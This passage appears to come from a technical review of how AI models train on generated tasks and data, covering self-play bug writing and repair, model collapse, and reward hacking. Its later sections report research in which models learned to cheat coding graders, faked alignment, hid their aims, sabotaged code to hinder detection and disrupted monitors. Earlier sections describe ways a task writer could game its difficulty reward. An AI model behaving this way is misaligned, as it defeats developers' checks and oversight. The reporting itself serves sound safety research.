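- the bug changes a minimum number of files and makes a minimum number of passing tests fail;
- weakening the tests hides at least some of these failures;
- every changed file contributes to the bug.

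For the last check, the program restores one file at a time and checks whether at least one failing test now passes. This catches bug writers that pad a small bug with irrelevant changes. But it also rejects a bug if no test can pass until the solver fixes two files together, and real bugs can be like this.

Because of the first check, people still supply part of the training signal. The model chooses what to break and which tests to run, but the project's developers put those tests in the repository.

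The program can turn a failed repair into a new bug, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. For example, if the solver restores the leap-year rule but gets century years wrong, the program can give it that code to fix in a fresh attempt. A failed repair contains the kind of mistake a programmer makes when writing code, whereas with deleted code the solver has to rebuild something that is missing. Wei and colleagues reuse failures only once, because further rounds would probably produce bugs similar to existing ones.

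### A reward for difficulty

The bug writer's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks;
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1;
- 1 − 1.8s if s is between 0 and 1.

A valid bug gets a reward of 0.82 if its solve rate is 0.1, 0.10 if it is 0.5, and −0.62 if it is 0.9. The reward therefore encourages bugs that the solver can fix but rarely does.

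In practice the bug writer can't aim for a solve rate close to zero, because the solver makes only about eight attempts at each bug. If its true chance of success is 10%, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, and the bug writer loses 0.8. With a true chance p and eight independent attempts, the average reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

This is 0.05 at p = 10% and peaks at 0.37 when p is about 26%. Wei and colleagues put the peak at around 20%. The target for GenEnv's task generator was 50%, but by GenEnv's measure a task at 26% still gives about three-quarters of the maximum learning signal.

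The solver's average reward is 2s − 1, so it is higher on easy bugs, while the bug writer's reward is higher on hard ones. As the solver improves, the bug writer gets less reward for bugs that used to be hard.

### Results against human-written issues

Wei and colleagues started from a version of Code World Model, Meta's open 32-billion-parameter coding model, that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They trained it for 150 steps on 512 graphics processors, 448 of which only generated attempts. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public problems.

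For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same model in the same containers on issues that people had written or selected, with the matching tests. Self-play stayed ahead of this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. The gains of 10.4 and 7.8 points are over the starting model, and the lead over the baseline is plotted without figures. They report a standard error of about two points on SWE-bench Verified.

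The self-play tasks contain only tests, but the improvement carried over to both benchmarks, which describe problems in ordinary language. Wei and colleagues had also tried having the model write issue descriptions, but these tended to copy the tests, make little sense, and fall into identical patterns.

They also varied parts of the method:

- With a plain request to introduce bugs, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and learned least from them. Asking it to remove substantial code worked better. Mixing such requests with ones to undo past changes from the project's history worked best.
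- Training only the solver, on valid and solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, gave weaker results than continuing to write new ones.
- Training only the bug writer made the model worse at fixing real issues.
- Ignoring the solve rate and rewarding every valid bug equally made almost no difference.

The last result is surprising, since the difficulty reward is supposed to keep tasks at the right level. Wei and colleagues suspect that one noisy number gives the bug writer too little information about what makes a bug hard. Even without that reward, the bugs change during training because the same weights write and repair them. The advantage over a fixed set of bugs seems to come more from this continual change, and perhaps from practice at finding tests and breaking code, than from controlling difficulty.

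The builder was already fairly agentic, since it had to explore an unfamiliar project, run commands, write several programs that worked together, and correct them when they failed. Its successor, a later version of the same model, was clearly better at repairing software. But each benchmark task is a single issue, so the results do not show whether the successor could manage a longer project.

### Self-play with almost no outside data

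Self-play SWE-RL adapts its difficulty reward from Absolute Zero, a 2025 method in which one model proposes coding tasks and improves its reasoning by solving them. R-Zero similarly trains a challenger and a solver together, across several subjects. Both methods use almost no outside data. SPICE instead bases its tasks on a collection of documents, and according to Wei and colleagues, it outperforms methods without such a source.

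Wei and colleagues argue that self-play without outside data can't teach a model anything beyond the rules of its environment and what it already knows. In their analogy, a person with only a Python interpreter could master every detail of the language but would not discover what real projects contain, such as how programmers organise a large web service or which mistakes they tend to make.

AlphaZero also learned from rules alone, but the rules of Go and chess determine which moves are good, so enough computation can find them. Python's rules do not determine how people write software, so Self-play SWE-RL gets that information from its repositories. The success of bugs based on past changes to the code suggests that this information matters.

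Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, Stanford and elsewhere tested how much a model can learn from self-play if it starts with no knowledge (*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, 2026). They trained two small networks from random weights. A generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a learner predicts the programs' output one byte at a time. One program starts at 1, then repeatedly prints the number and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

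They first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. But a program can make its output as hard as it likes by adding random bytes, from which the learner gains nothing. They chose this reward instead:

r = |⟨∇L, P ⊙ δ⟩|.

The gradient ∇L shows how the learner's weights should change to predict the new output better. δ is the change in the weights since halfway through the training so far, and P rescales each weight's change as the training algorithm does. The reward is high when learning from the new output would move the weights in the same direction as they have moved recently. Output that the learner has mastered produces almost no gradient, and random bytes produce a gradient with no consistent relation to that recent movement.

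The learner got steadily better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, although neither network had trained on any of these. It improved much faster than a learner trained on programs drawn at random from the same language. By round 512, the generator had written a program for the Fibonacci numbers. Cowsik and colleagues found no such program among 164 million random ones. The learner also picked up tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input.

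To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues separate facts about a particular world from patterns common to many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting. They write the prediction error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of information it has about the particular world, and D_u the amount of general structure it has seen. E is the error that remains in any case, and the other letters are constants. Self-play can increase D_u without limit, but D_c stays fixed, so the third term never shrinks. A learner can discover from programs alone that sequences often repeat, but not that Paris is the capital of France.

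The formula is an interpretation that fits the results, and the experiments did not measure D_c and D_u separately. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and Cowsik and colleagues used ordinary text and DNA sequences to choose some training settings. A learner trained on artificial grammars also did better on text and code, though worse on images and sound. Still, the results make Wei and colleagues' claim more precise. Self-play from nothing can teach patterns useful elsewhere, but facts about the world have to come from outside the self-play.

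### How a self-set curriculum can stall

A bug writer can earn its best reward while the solver learns nothing, whereas a player in a two-player game can keep winning only by playing better. Wei and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. If the bug writer could write the tests, it could add one that passes at random 26% of the time. If tests had to give consistent results, it could make the outcome depend on an arbitrary calculation from the text of the solution. If it could not change the tests, it could hide a random failure in the code and make the whole project too confusing for the solver to find it.

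A bug writer with less freedom could vary only one narrow kind of difficulty. For example, once a solver can multiply six-digit numbers, a task writer could move on to seven digits, then eight. The solve rate would stay at the level that earns the most reward, but the solver would practise only multiplication and eventually stop improving even at that. Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on varied real data and stopping the task writer's training before it finds such strategies. Instability and gibberish output kept them from training their own model for longer, so their results do not show when it would have stopped improving.

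Evidence that self-play can stall comes from mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 theorems written for the proof assistant Lean. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a problem writer produced a related and supposedly easier one. The problem writer's reward was 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on the new problem, or zero if the solver never succeeded or the problem was among the easiest 30% in its batch.

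With this reward alone, the problem writer drifted towards long, convoluted statements. Eventually, more than 80% of its problems required a proof that at least one of several claims was true, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The problems' conclusions were also nearly ten times as long. The solver had more problems suitable for training than before, but they helped it less in proving the original theorems.

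Bailey and colleagues then added a guide, a copy of the starting model that scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to the unproved theorem. They multiplied the problem writer's reward by this score. The generated problems stayed similar in length and form to the originals, and the estimated share of theorems that the solver would eventually prove rose from 65.5% to 67.1%. The gain is small, since such estimates varied by about 1.1 points depending on which data went into them. After 6.3 million attempts, the solver had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters could prove with four attempts at each theorem.

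Two simpler versions of the problem writer did worse. One had no guide, was not given the unproved theorems, and learned only from the solve rate. It drifted away from useful problems and helped no more than ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was given the theorems but did not learn, so it helped only until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem it wrote. The guide depended on people, who had read generated problems over a long trial run and revised its instructions to penalise the faults they found.

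The solver can stall training too. With one common training method, its answers became so uniform that it solved almost every problem either on every attempt or on none. The problem writer then received no reward and could not learn.

### Drift away from real bugs

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found a similar drift in software. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write and fix bugs in single Python functions, and rewarded it for writing bugs of medium difficulty. They tested it on 127 new programming tasks, each with four faulty programs. People made one by adding a bug to correct code and another by editing a model's faulty program. Two further models produced the other two while trying to solve the task.

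The model kept getting better at fixing the bugs it wrote, but on the test bugs it improved at first and then got worse, especially on those that people had written or edited. A test suite can show that a change breaks a program, but not whether a programmer would make that change.

Choi and colleagues' remedy uses 900 example bugs from the same four sources. They reward the bug writer for changes that resemble the examples, and sometimes give the solver an example to fix instead of a generated bug. The average share of test bugs that the model fixed was:

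| Training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Solver only, with example bugs | 27.9% |
| Self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play, with example bugs for the solver | 29.5% |
| Self-play, with a reward for resemblance | 30.9% |
| Self-play with both | 36.1% |

Practice on the examples helped much less without the reward for resemblance, so practice alone explains little of the gain. As few as 50 examples brought some improvement. But most of the gain came on the models' bugs. On the bugs that people introduced into correct code, the full method beat ordinary self-play by only 1.3 points, less than two tasks out of 127.

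### Adding a teacher

Self-play can also waste most of its tasks. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model attempted each of 63 generated bugs in real repositories four times. It failed every attempt at 47 of them and fixed three every time. Only the other 13, or 21%, gave the mixed results that reinforcement learning needs. A second model, the teacher, fixed 17 of the 47 at least once in four attempts.

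SWE-growth uses such differences to decide how to train on each bug. If the student never fixes the bug but the teacher does in at least half of its attempts, the student imitates the teacher's repair and then tries again. If the student now succeeds sometimes, but less often than the teacher, SWE-growth uses the bug for reinforcement learning. The bug writer earns a reward when a bug is useful for either step.

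Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct in this way, starting from 101 real issues, and compared it with their own versions of Self-play SWE-RL. They gave each version the same short initial training on another model's repairs. The table shows scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Method | Before training | After initial training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play SWE-RL | 27.7% | 28.2% | 28.6% | 29.1% |
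| Self-play SWE-RL with a teacher | 27.7% | 28.4% | 29.2% | 29.9% |
| SWE-growth | 27.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 31.7% |

The student stayed well below its teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 38.5%. Training the student only to imitate the teacher's repairs on about 6,800 tasks gave it a score of 30.8%, but lowered its score on a separate test of command-line work. SWE-growth instead raised that score from 11.0% to 17.2%.

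These figures need replication. The first round of SWE-growth used only 36 examples for imitation and nine bugs for reinforcement learning, which is very little data for a gain of almost two points. The reported uncertainty comes from testing each trained model three times and does not cover variation between training runs. The comparison was also small and used a different model, so it is weak evidence of how Self-play SWE-RL would perform at the scale Wei and colleagues used.

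In another test, the teacher was slightly weaker than the student, solving 192 of 688 tasks to the student's 195. After training, the student solved 208. A weaker teacher can help because it succeeds on some tasks that the student fails. The trained student also solved 25 tasks that neither model had solved before. Some of these may be luck, since an unchanged model would also solve a few tasks on a second attempt that it had missed on the first.

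The gains soon levelled off. With 101 starting issues, further rounds raised the SWE-Bench Pro score only from 31.7% to 32.0%. With 1,000 starting issues, the score reached 33.3%, but the score on command-line work was lower than with 101. Using more real issues therefore raised the score the model could reach on similar work, but didn't make it better in general.

### Tasks without a ready-made check

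The task writer's job is easier in Lean, where a new theorem comes with a way to check any proof of it, and in real repositories, where a bug comes with the project's tests. Bailey and colleagues point out that in robotics, by contrast, the task writer would have to supply a goal, a simulated world and a way to score the result. They suggest that one model could write the goal, another simulate the world, and a third judge the outcome from images. An error by any of the three could teach the solver something false. They are still hopeful, because people often learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own answers imperfectly.

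Project length is another obstacle. Wei and colleagues note that a large software project can involve thousands of connected decisions over several months, and that tests can't fully judge the result. They suggest training models to check their own work along the way instead of relying on one score at the end. This would again depend on how well a model can judge an unfinished project.

Self-play may also prepare a model poorly for working with people, which Wei and colleagues illustrate with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and two copies of a program could learn to play that way against each other. But people often refuse offers they consider unfair, so a program trained only against itself would make offers that many of them reject.

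## The model collapse experiments: repeated training on generated data

Self-play SWE-RL uses ordinary code to check each generated bug before the model trains on it. Experiments on *model collapse* have no such check. Each model in a sequence trains on the unfiltered output of the previous one, and over many rounds the output becomes less varied and less accurate.

### Nine generations of a small language model

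Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, published in Nature as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They carried this process on to the ninth generation and repeated the whole experiment five times.

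The experiments measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on wikitext2 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the original text. When later generations saw none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance degraded only slightly.

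The models lost rare content first. Later generations increasingly wrote passages to which the first model assigned high probability. They also began to produce passages that the first model would almost never have written, because each generation learned its predecessor's mistakes. In one example, the ninth generation continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repeated phrases might be the cause, but penalising repetition made the models worse.

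Part of the narrowing may come from generating the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation and so favours common wording from the start. The builder also had almost no agency, since it only continued text, and nothing in the loop judged whether a continuation was good.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues name three kinds of error that can build up over generations of models. The main one, *statistical approximation error*, arises because every dataset is finite. If a fact appears in one passage in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 passages, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. If none does, the next model cannot learn the fact from those passages.

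*Functional expressivity error* arises when a model is too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve cannot represent data with two separate peaks. If this were the only error, it would distort the data only in the first generation, because later models would just have to copy the simplified version. *Functional approximation error* comes from the training procedure, which may produce a poor fit even when the model is flexible and the data unlimited.

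### The simplest case

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is enough to show the first kind of error. Fit one to n numbers, draw n new numbers from it, fit another to those, and repeat. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the current curve, and x̄ the average of the n numbers drawn from it. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the data most probable, estimates the next variance as

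s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

This estimate tends to be too small because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to μ. The size of the bias follows from rewriting the sum:

Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)².

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ². The second has an expected value of σ², because the average of n draws has a variance of σ²/n. The expected value of s² is therefore (nσ² − σ²)/n, or σ²(1 − 1/n). Every round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds it is

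σ₀²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ,

where σ₀² is the original variance. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. With n = 10,000, 99% remains.

The average understates the typical loss of variance. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 13% of its variance after 100 rounds, but a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average to 37%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the outcome of a single run matters more in practice, because nobody can afford to train many sequences of large models and average the results.

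Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the variance estimate but does not prevent the collapse. The expected variance stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The changes multiply, so equal percentage rises and falls reduce the variance over time. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value.

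### Keeping the original data

These results assume that each generation's data replace the data before them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the generated data to everything already collected. The difference is easiest to see in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. With T examples per round and random noise of variance σ² in the answers, replacing the data gives an error after k rounds of

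σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × k.

Keeping all the data changes this to

σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many rounds follow. The data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set at that point, so their noise moves the model 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

Keeping the old data also makes the training set larger, which could explain the benefit by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third method, which discards the old data but generates a larger dataset each round, matching the size of the accumulated data. The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's error.

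| Round | Replace the data | Replace with a growing generated dataset | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A larger generated dataset slows the growth, but the error still has no upper limit unless the original data remain.

Experiments with language models gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. For each round, they generated a dataset of the same size and trained a new model from scratch. Replacing the old data with each new dataset raised the prediction error for every model, and by the eighth round one model was producing nonexistent words such as "possibilitant". Keeping all the data, including the original stories, left the error the same or lower. When they kept all the generated data but dropped the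 original stories, the models still got worse, but more slowly.

The result was less clear for images of faces, where keeping all the data greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it within the rounds tested. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

### When a small generated share still hurts

Keeping the earlier data stops the error from growing without limit, but it doesn't make generated data as useful as real data. In the regression example, the hundredth model has trained on 100 times as much data as the first and is still less accurate. With that much real data, its error would be less than a hundredth of the first model's.

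Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied this cost directly. They considered a single round of regression on n examples, of which a share p are generated. When n is much larger than d, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where c² measures how far the generated answers differ systematically from real ones. More data reduce the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling at p²c². Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that generated data can stop further improvement even when they make up only 1% of the total.

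How much this matters depends on how accurate the model already is. If σ² and c² are both 1, a generated share of 1% keeps the error from falling below 0.0001. With 100 inputs, the first term stays above that level until the dataset reaches a million examples. A share of 10% keeps the error from falling below 0.01, and the first term drops to that level at 10,000 examples.

Generated data can also help under the same theory. With 100 inputs, σ² = 1 and c² = 0.1, adding 1,000 generated examples to 1,000 real ones reduces the error from about 0.11 to 0.08, but adding 100,000 generated examples to 100,000 real ones raises it from about 0.001 to 0.026. Generated data are therefore most useful when real examples are scarce, as in many agent tasks. Giving generated examples less weight reduces the harm, but the best weight for them approaches zero as real data become plentiful.

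Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and imitations written by another GPT-2 model. Even moderate shares of imitations slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but this experiment showed only the slowdown. When the data consisted only of imitations, deeper models did better than shallower ones on smaller datasets but worse beyond about 30 billion tokens.

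In both story experiments, larger language models had also written the "real" stories. The harm came from a weaker model's imperfect copies of them, which suggests that how much the training data differs from the target matters more than whether a person wrote it.

### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the average error, which may rise sharply, rise at all, or grow without limit. Four concern the output, which may lose its variance, lose or blur together whole categories, lose rare cases, or include things that do not occur in the real data. The eighth is a change in how quickly error falls with more data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, treat this change as the central problem.

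Researchers can disagree about whether the same model has collapsed. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this a collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that keeping earlier data avoids collapse.

The kinds of collapse these definitions describe can also have different causes. In Shumailov and colleagues' theorem about normal distributions, the variance vanishes and the expected error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error grows because each new mean is slightly off and the means drift away from the original, not because the variance is lost.

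Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely for models trained on web data, because developers do not delete the existing web after training each model. Schaeffer also co-wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so this conclusion partly defends earlier work. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in a finite sample, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models on web-scale data before noticing the onset of total collapse. They do expect models to lose rare cases, but consider it unclear how many and how quickly.

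Losing rare cases could matter a great deal for agents. Hu and colleagues found that recoveries from errors are already rare in agents' trajectories. A successor could fail to learn some of these recoveries with little change in its average score on short tasks, then fail on longer tasks where it has to recover several times.

### What a checker adds

A model can generate good answers but fail to pick them out. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a model to predict eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. Its standard answer was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of the matrices. When the researchers generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of them. But the candidate the model gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%.

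A checker that finds the good candidates adds information that the generator could not supply on its own. The next model can then learn from answers better than the generator's usual ones.

Feng and colleagues worked out how accurate the checker must be when every question has two possible answers. Let φ be the share of right answers that the checker keeps and ψ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers learns the correct rule if the generator's error rate is below

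p* = 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ).

If the generator's error rate is above p*, the model trained on the kept answers learns the opposite of the correct rule. At p*, right and wrong answers are equally common among those kept. Without a checker, every answer is kept (φ = ψ = 1), so the generator can be wrong up to 50% of the time. A checker that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises this limit to 75%, and one that keeps 90% and 10% raises it to 90%.

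The formula depends on the ratio of ψ to φ, as does the arithmetic for proof checkers. A strict checker that discards many right answers can still work if it discards a larger share of the wrong ones and the generator can produce enough data. But the theorem treats both answers symmetrically and assumes the checker judges each example independently. It does not cover a checker that always accepts one kind of mistake.

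Feng and colleagues also tested selection on news summaries written by Llama 2. Training on all the summaries gave a worse model than the one that wrote them. Training only on summaries selected by a checker could give a better model, even when the checker was imperfect. A stronger checker was not always more useful, since selecting with Llama 3 gave worse results than having Llama 2 select its own summaries.

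Models trained repeatedly on data filtered by a checker can also inherit the checker's limits. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) simulated this with linear regression. Without filtering, the models moved further and further from the truth. With a suitable checker, they stayed stable but converged on the checker's estimate of the truth. If that estimate is slightly wrong, more rounds of training would not remove the error.

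Stability can also come from the source of the data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. In its theory, a model can learn entirely from generated data without collapsing if that data traces back only to stable sources. A single round of distillation roughly fits this condition. FireAct's student models copied GPT-4, which did not change in response to them, so errors could not build up over generations.

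### Right answers that are all alike

A checker can keep wrong answers out of the training data without keeping the right ones varied. For example, an agent might fix a bug by one method in 90% of its successful attempts and by another in the other 10%. If a developer keeps eight successful attempts, there is a 43% chance that none of them uses the second method. A successor that learns only from those eight may never use it, even though all eight pass the tests. The same sampling error shrinks the normal distribution, but here it affects only the right answers.

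This may help explain why pass@k fell for large k in the mathematics experiments of Song and colleagues and of Yue and colleagues.

Using several models as sources may help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) proposes diversity among models as a remedy for a progressive narrowing of ideas. But models from one family may share habits, as they do when they act as judges, so adding models does not guarantee more variety.

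### Filtering and generating data for one model

Developers now treat generated data differently at different stages of training. For the first stage of V4.1-Flash's training, which used 45 trillion tokens of text and images, DeepSeek removed model-written content that added little new information, including output from weaker models and poor machine translations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls such text "implicit duplication" because it mostly rewords existing information, and warns that it may become harmful over long training. DeepSeek also avoided generating image data on a large scale because it thought the web already supplied enough visual knowledge. It does not report how much the filtering improved the model.

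In post-training, by contrast, DeepSeek relied on tasks that agents had built. The two policies are compatible because a reworded web page adds little information to the original, while a generated coding task comes with a real repository and tests that check whether a solution works. DeepSeek also removes duplicate tasks, and the user sessions and public repositories used to build the tasks keep adding material that the model did not generate.

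Reinforcement learning resembles the replacement experiments in that the model trains mainly on its latest attempts. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek excludes tokens from versions of the model that are too far out of date. But every attempt also receives a score based on what happened in the environment, and Shumailov and colleagues' loop had no such score.

These scores alone do not preserve different ways of solving a task. DeepSeek trains versions of the model in different scaffolds or with different settings, then merges their weights to start the next run. Merging combines what the versions have learned and might preserve some variety, but DeepSeek reports its benefits only in task scores and the number of tokens the model needs.

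## Reward hacking and subliminal learning: flaws that pass to the trained model

Scores from an environment can stop a model from getting worse as it trains on its own attempts, but a wrong score teaches it something its developers did not intend. A successor can also pick up unwanted traits from a builder's examples, even when every example looks harmless. In 2025, Anthropic trained models in coding environments with faulty graders and found that learning to cheat changed their behaviour elsewhere. The same year, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model could acquire its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers the teacher had generated.

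### How training finds a flaw in the grader

A coding agent can reward hack by making the tests report success without fixing the bug. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this behaviour even if the agent rarely tries it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a bug it cannot fix, and one of them passes the tests this way. Under the group-relative method that DeepSeek used for R1, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt gets −0.38, so training strongly favours the hack.

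Long training runs also give a model many chances to find a trick by chance. A trick that a model tried once in 100,000 attempts would appear about 53 times in a run as long as R1-Zero's, even if training did not make it more common.

A model that learns to exploit some flaws in a grader may go on to exploit others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems whose graders have 26 kinds of flaw. After training on some of these flaws, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models exploited the other kinds more often, whether or not they were asked to cheat. Qwen models did so only when asked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, similarly describes how a shortcut for one task can grow into a general habit of pursuing whatever the grader rewards.

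### Anthropic's experiment with production environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning can develop *emergent misalignment*, which is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow kind of task the model trained on. Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect when they trained models to write insecure code, and the models then also lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

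Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and describe the original design:

1. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to exploit the graders. In one version, they described these exploits in the prompt. In the other, they trained the model on invented documents about them, such as news articles and blog posts.
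2. In the version with documents, they then trained the model briefly on coding transcripts from an earlier production run.
3. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production environments, with graders that it could exploit.
4. They ran six tests of misbehaviour unrelated to those tasks.

Learning to cheat, not the invented documents alone, made the model do worse on these tests. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. Evoke Security (2025) reports that the model hid its true aims in 50% of its responses and, 12% of the time, sabotaged code in a way that would make cheating harder for researchers to detect.

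The sabotage matters most when one model helps train the next. A builder that weakens a grader gives its successor more chances to cheat, and the successor could then weaken the next grader further. The test measured the sabotage but not its effect on a later model.

### What reduced the spread

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a later study, lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's experiment: preventing the cheating, safety training on diverse situations, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Anthropic describes a related experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of cheating paired with prompts that asked for it, and the model did not learn to cheat.

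The Decoder reports that prompts strictly forbidding the tricks made sabotage and lying more likely. A plausible explanation is that the model learns how to treat instructions as well as how to write code. If the prompt forbids a trick that the grader rewards, the model learns that disobedience is rewarded. Using a trick that the prompt allows involves no disobedience, so the model has less to carry over to other situations.

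These remedies may hide misbehaviour without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, it reached 31.2%.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness: prompts that resembled the inoculation could trigger misbehaviour even if they had the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker when the model trained on its own outputs or when the examples included reasoning, conditions closer to how Anthropic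 uses the method. A developer who trains an agent on faulty coding tasks therefore needs to look for misbehaviour in coding tasks as well as in conversation.

### Results with open models

Golechha and colleagues trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on contest programming problems with three deliberate flaws. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most settings. When about 70,000 invented documents replaced these hints, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved after training with the documents.

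| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misbehaviour comes from one test, about framing a colleague. Without it, the average for the first run falls from 12.8% to about 2.4%. The same training with the exploits disabled also made the 7-billion-parameter model behave slightly worse, so cheating explains only part of its score. The 32-billion-parameter model showed a clear increase in misbehaviour over its control. Unlike in Anthropic's experiment, the documents alone made two of the four models behave worse before reinforcement learning began.

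When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the hints, all the models learned to cheat, but misbehaviour fell in the largest GPT-OSS model. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, which used only reinforcement learning, also found cheating without severe misbehaviour elsewhere. Together, the experiments show that models readily learn to exploit faulty graders, but how far other misbehaviour spreads depends on the model and the rest of its training.

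### A reward model with a hidden fault

A grader model can pick up a broad fault from narrow training. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned a leading open reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as the better one. A second version used financial questions. They tested both versions on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, careers and home safety.

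The original reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. After the medical training it did so for 87.6% of pairs, and after the financial training for 97.6%. A control trained to score the politer of two sound medical answers higher gave the harmful answer the higher score in only 9.5% of pairs. The fault was less common on broad, open-ended questions, where the medical version scored the harmful answer higher in 17% of pairs and the financial version in 37%.

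On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the overall score fell by only about five points, and both versions still beat another leading reward model. A developer who checked only this score could miss the fault and then train a successor that gives harmful advice in fields the bad data never covered.

### The Hugging Face incident

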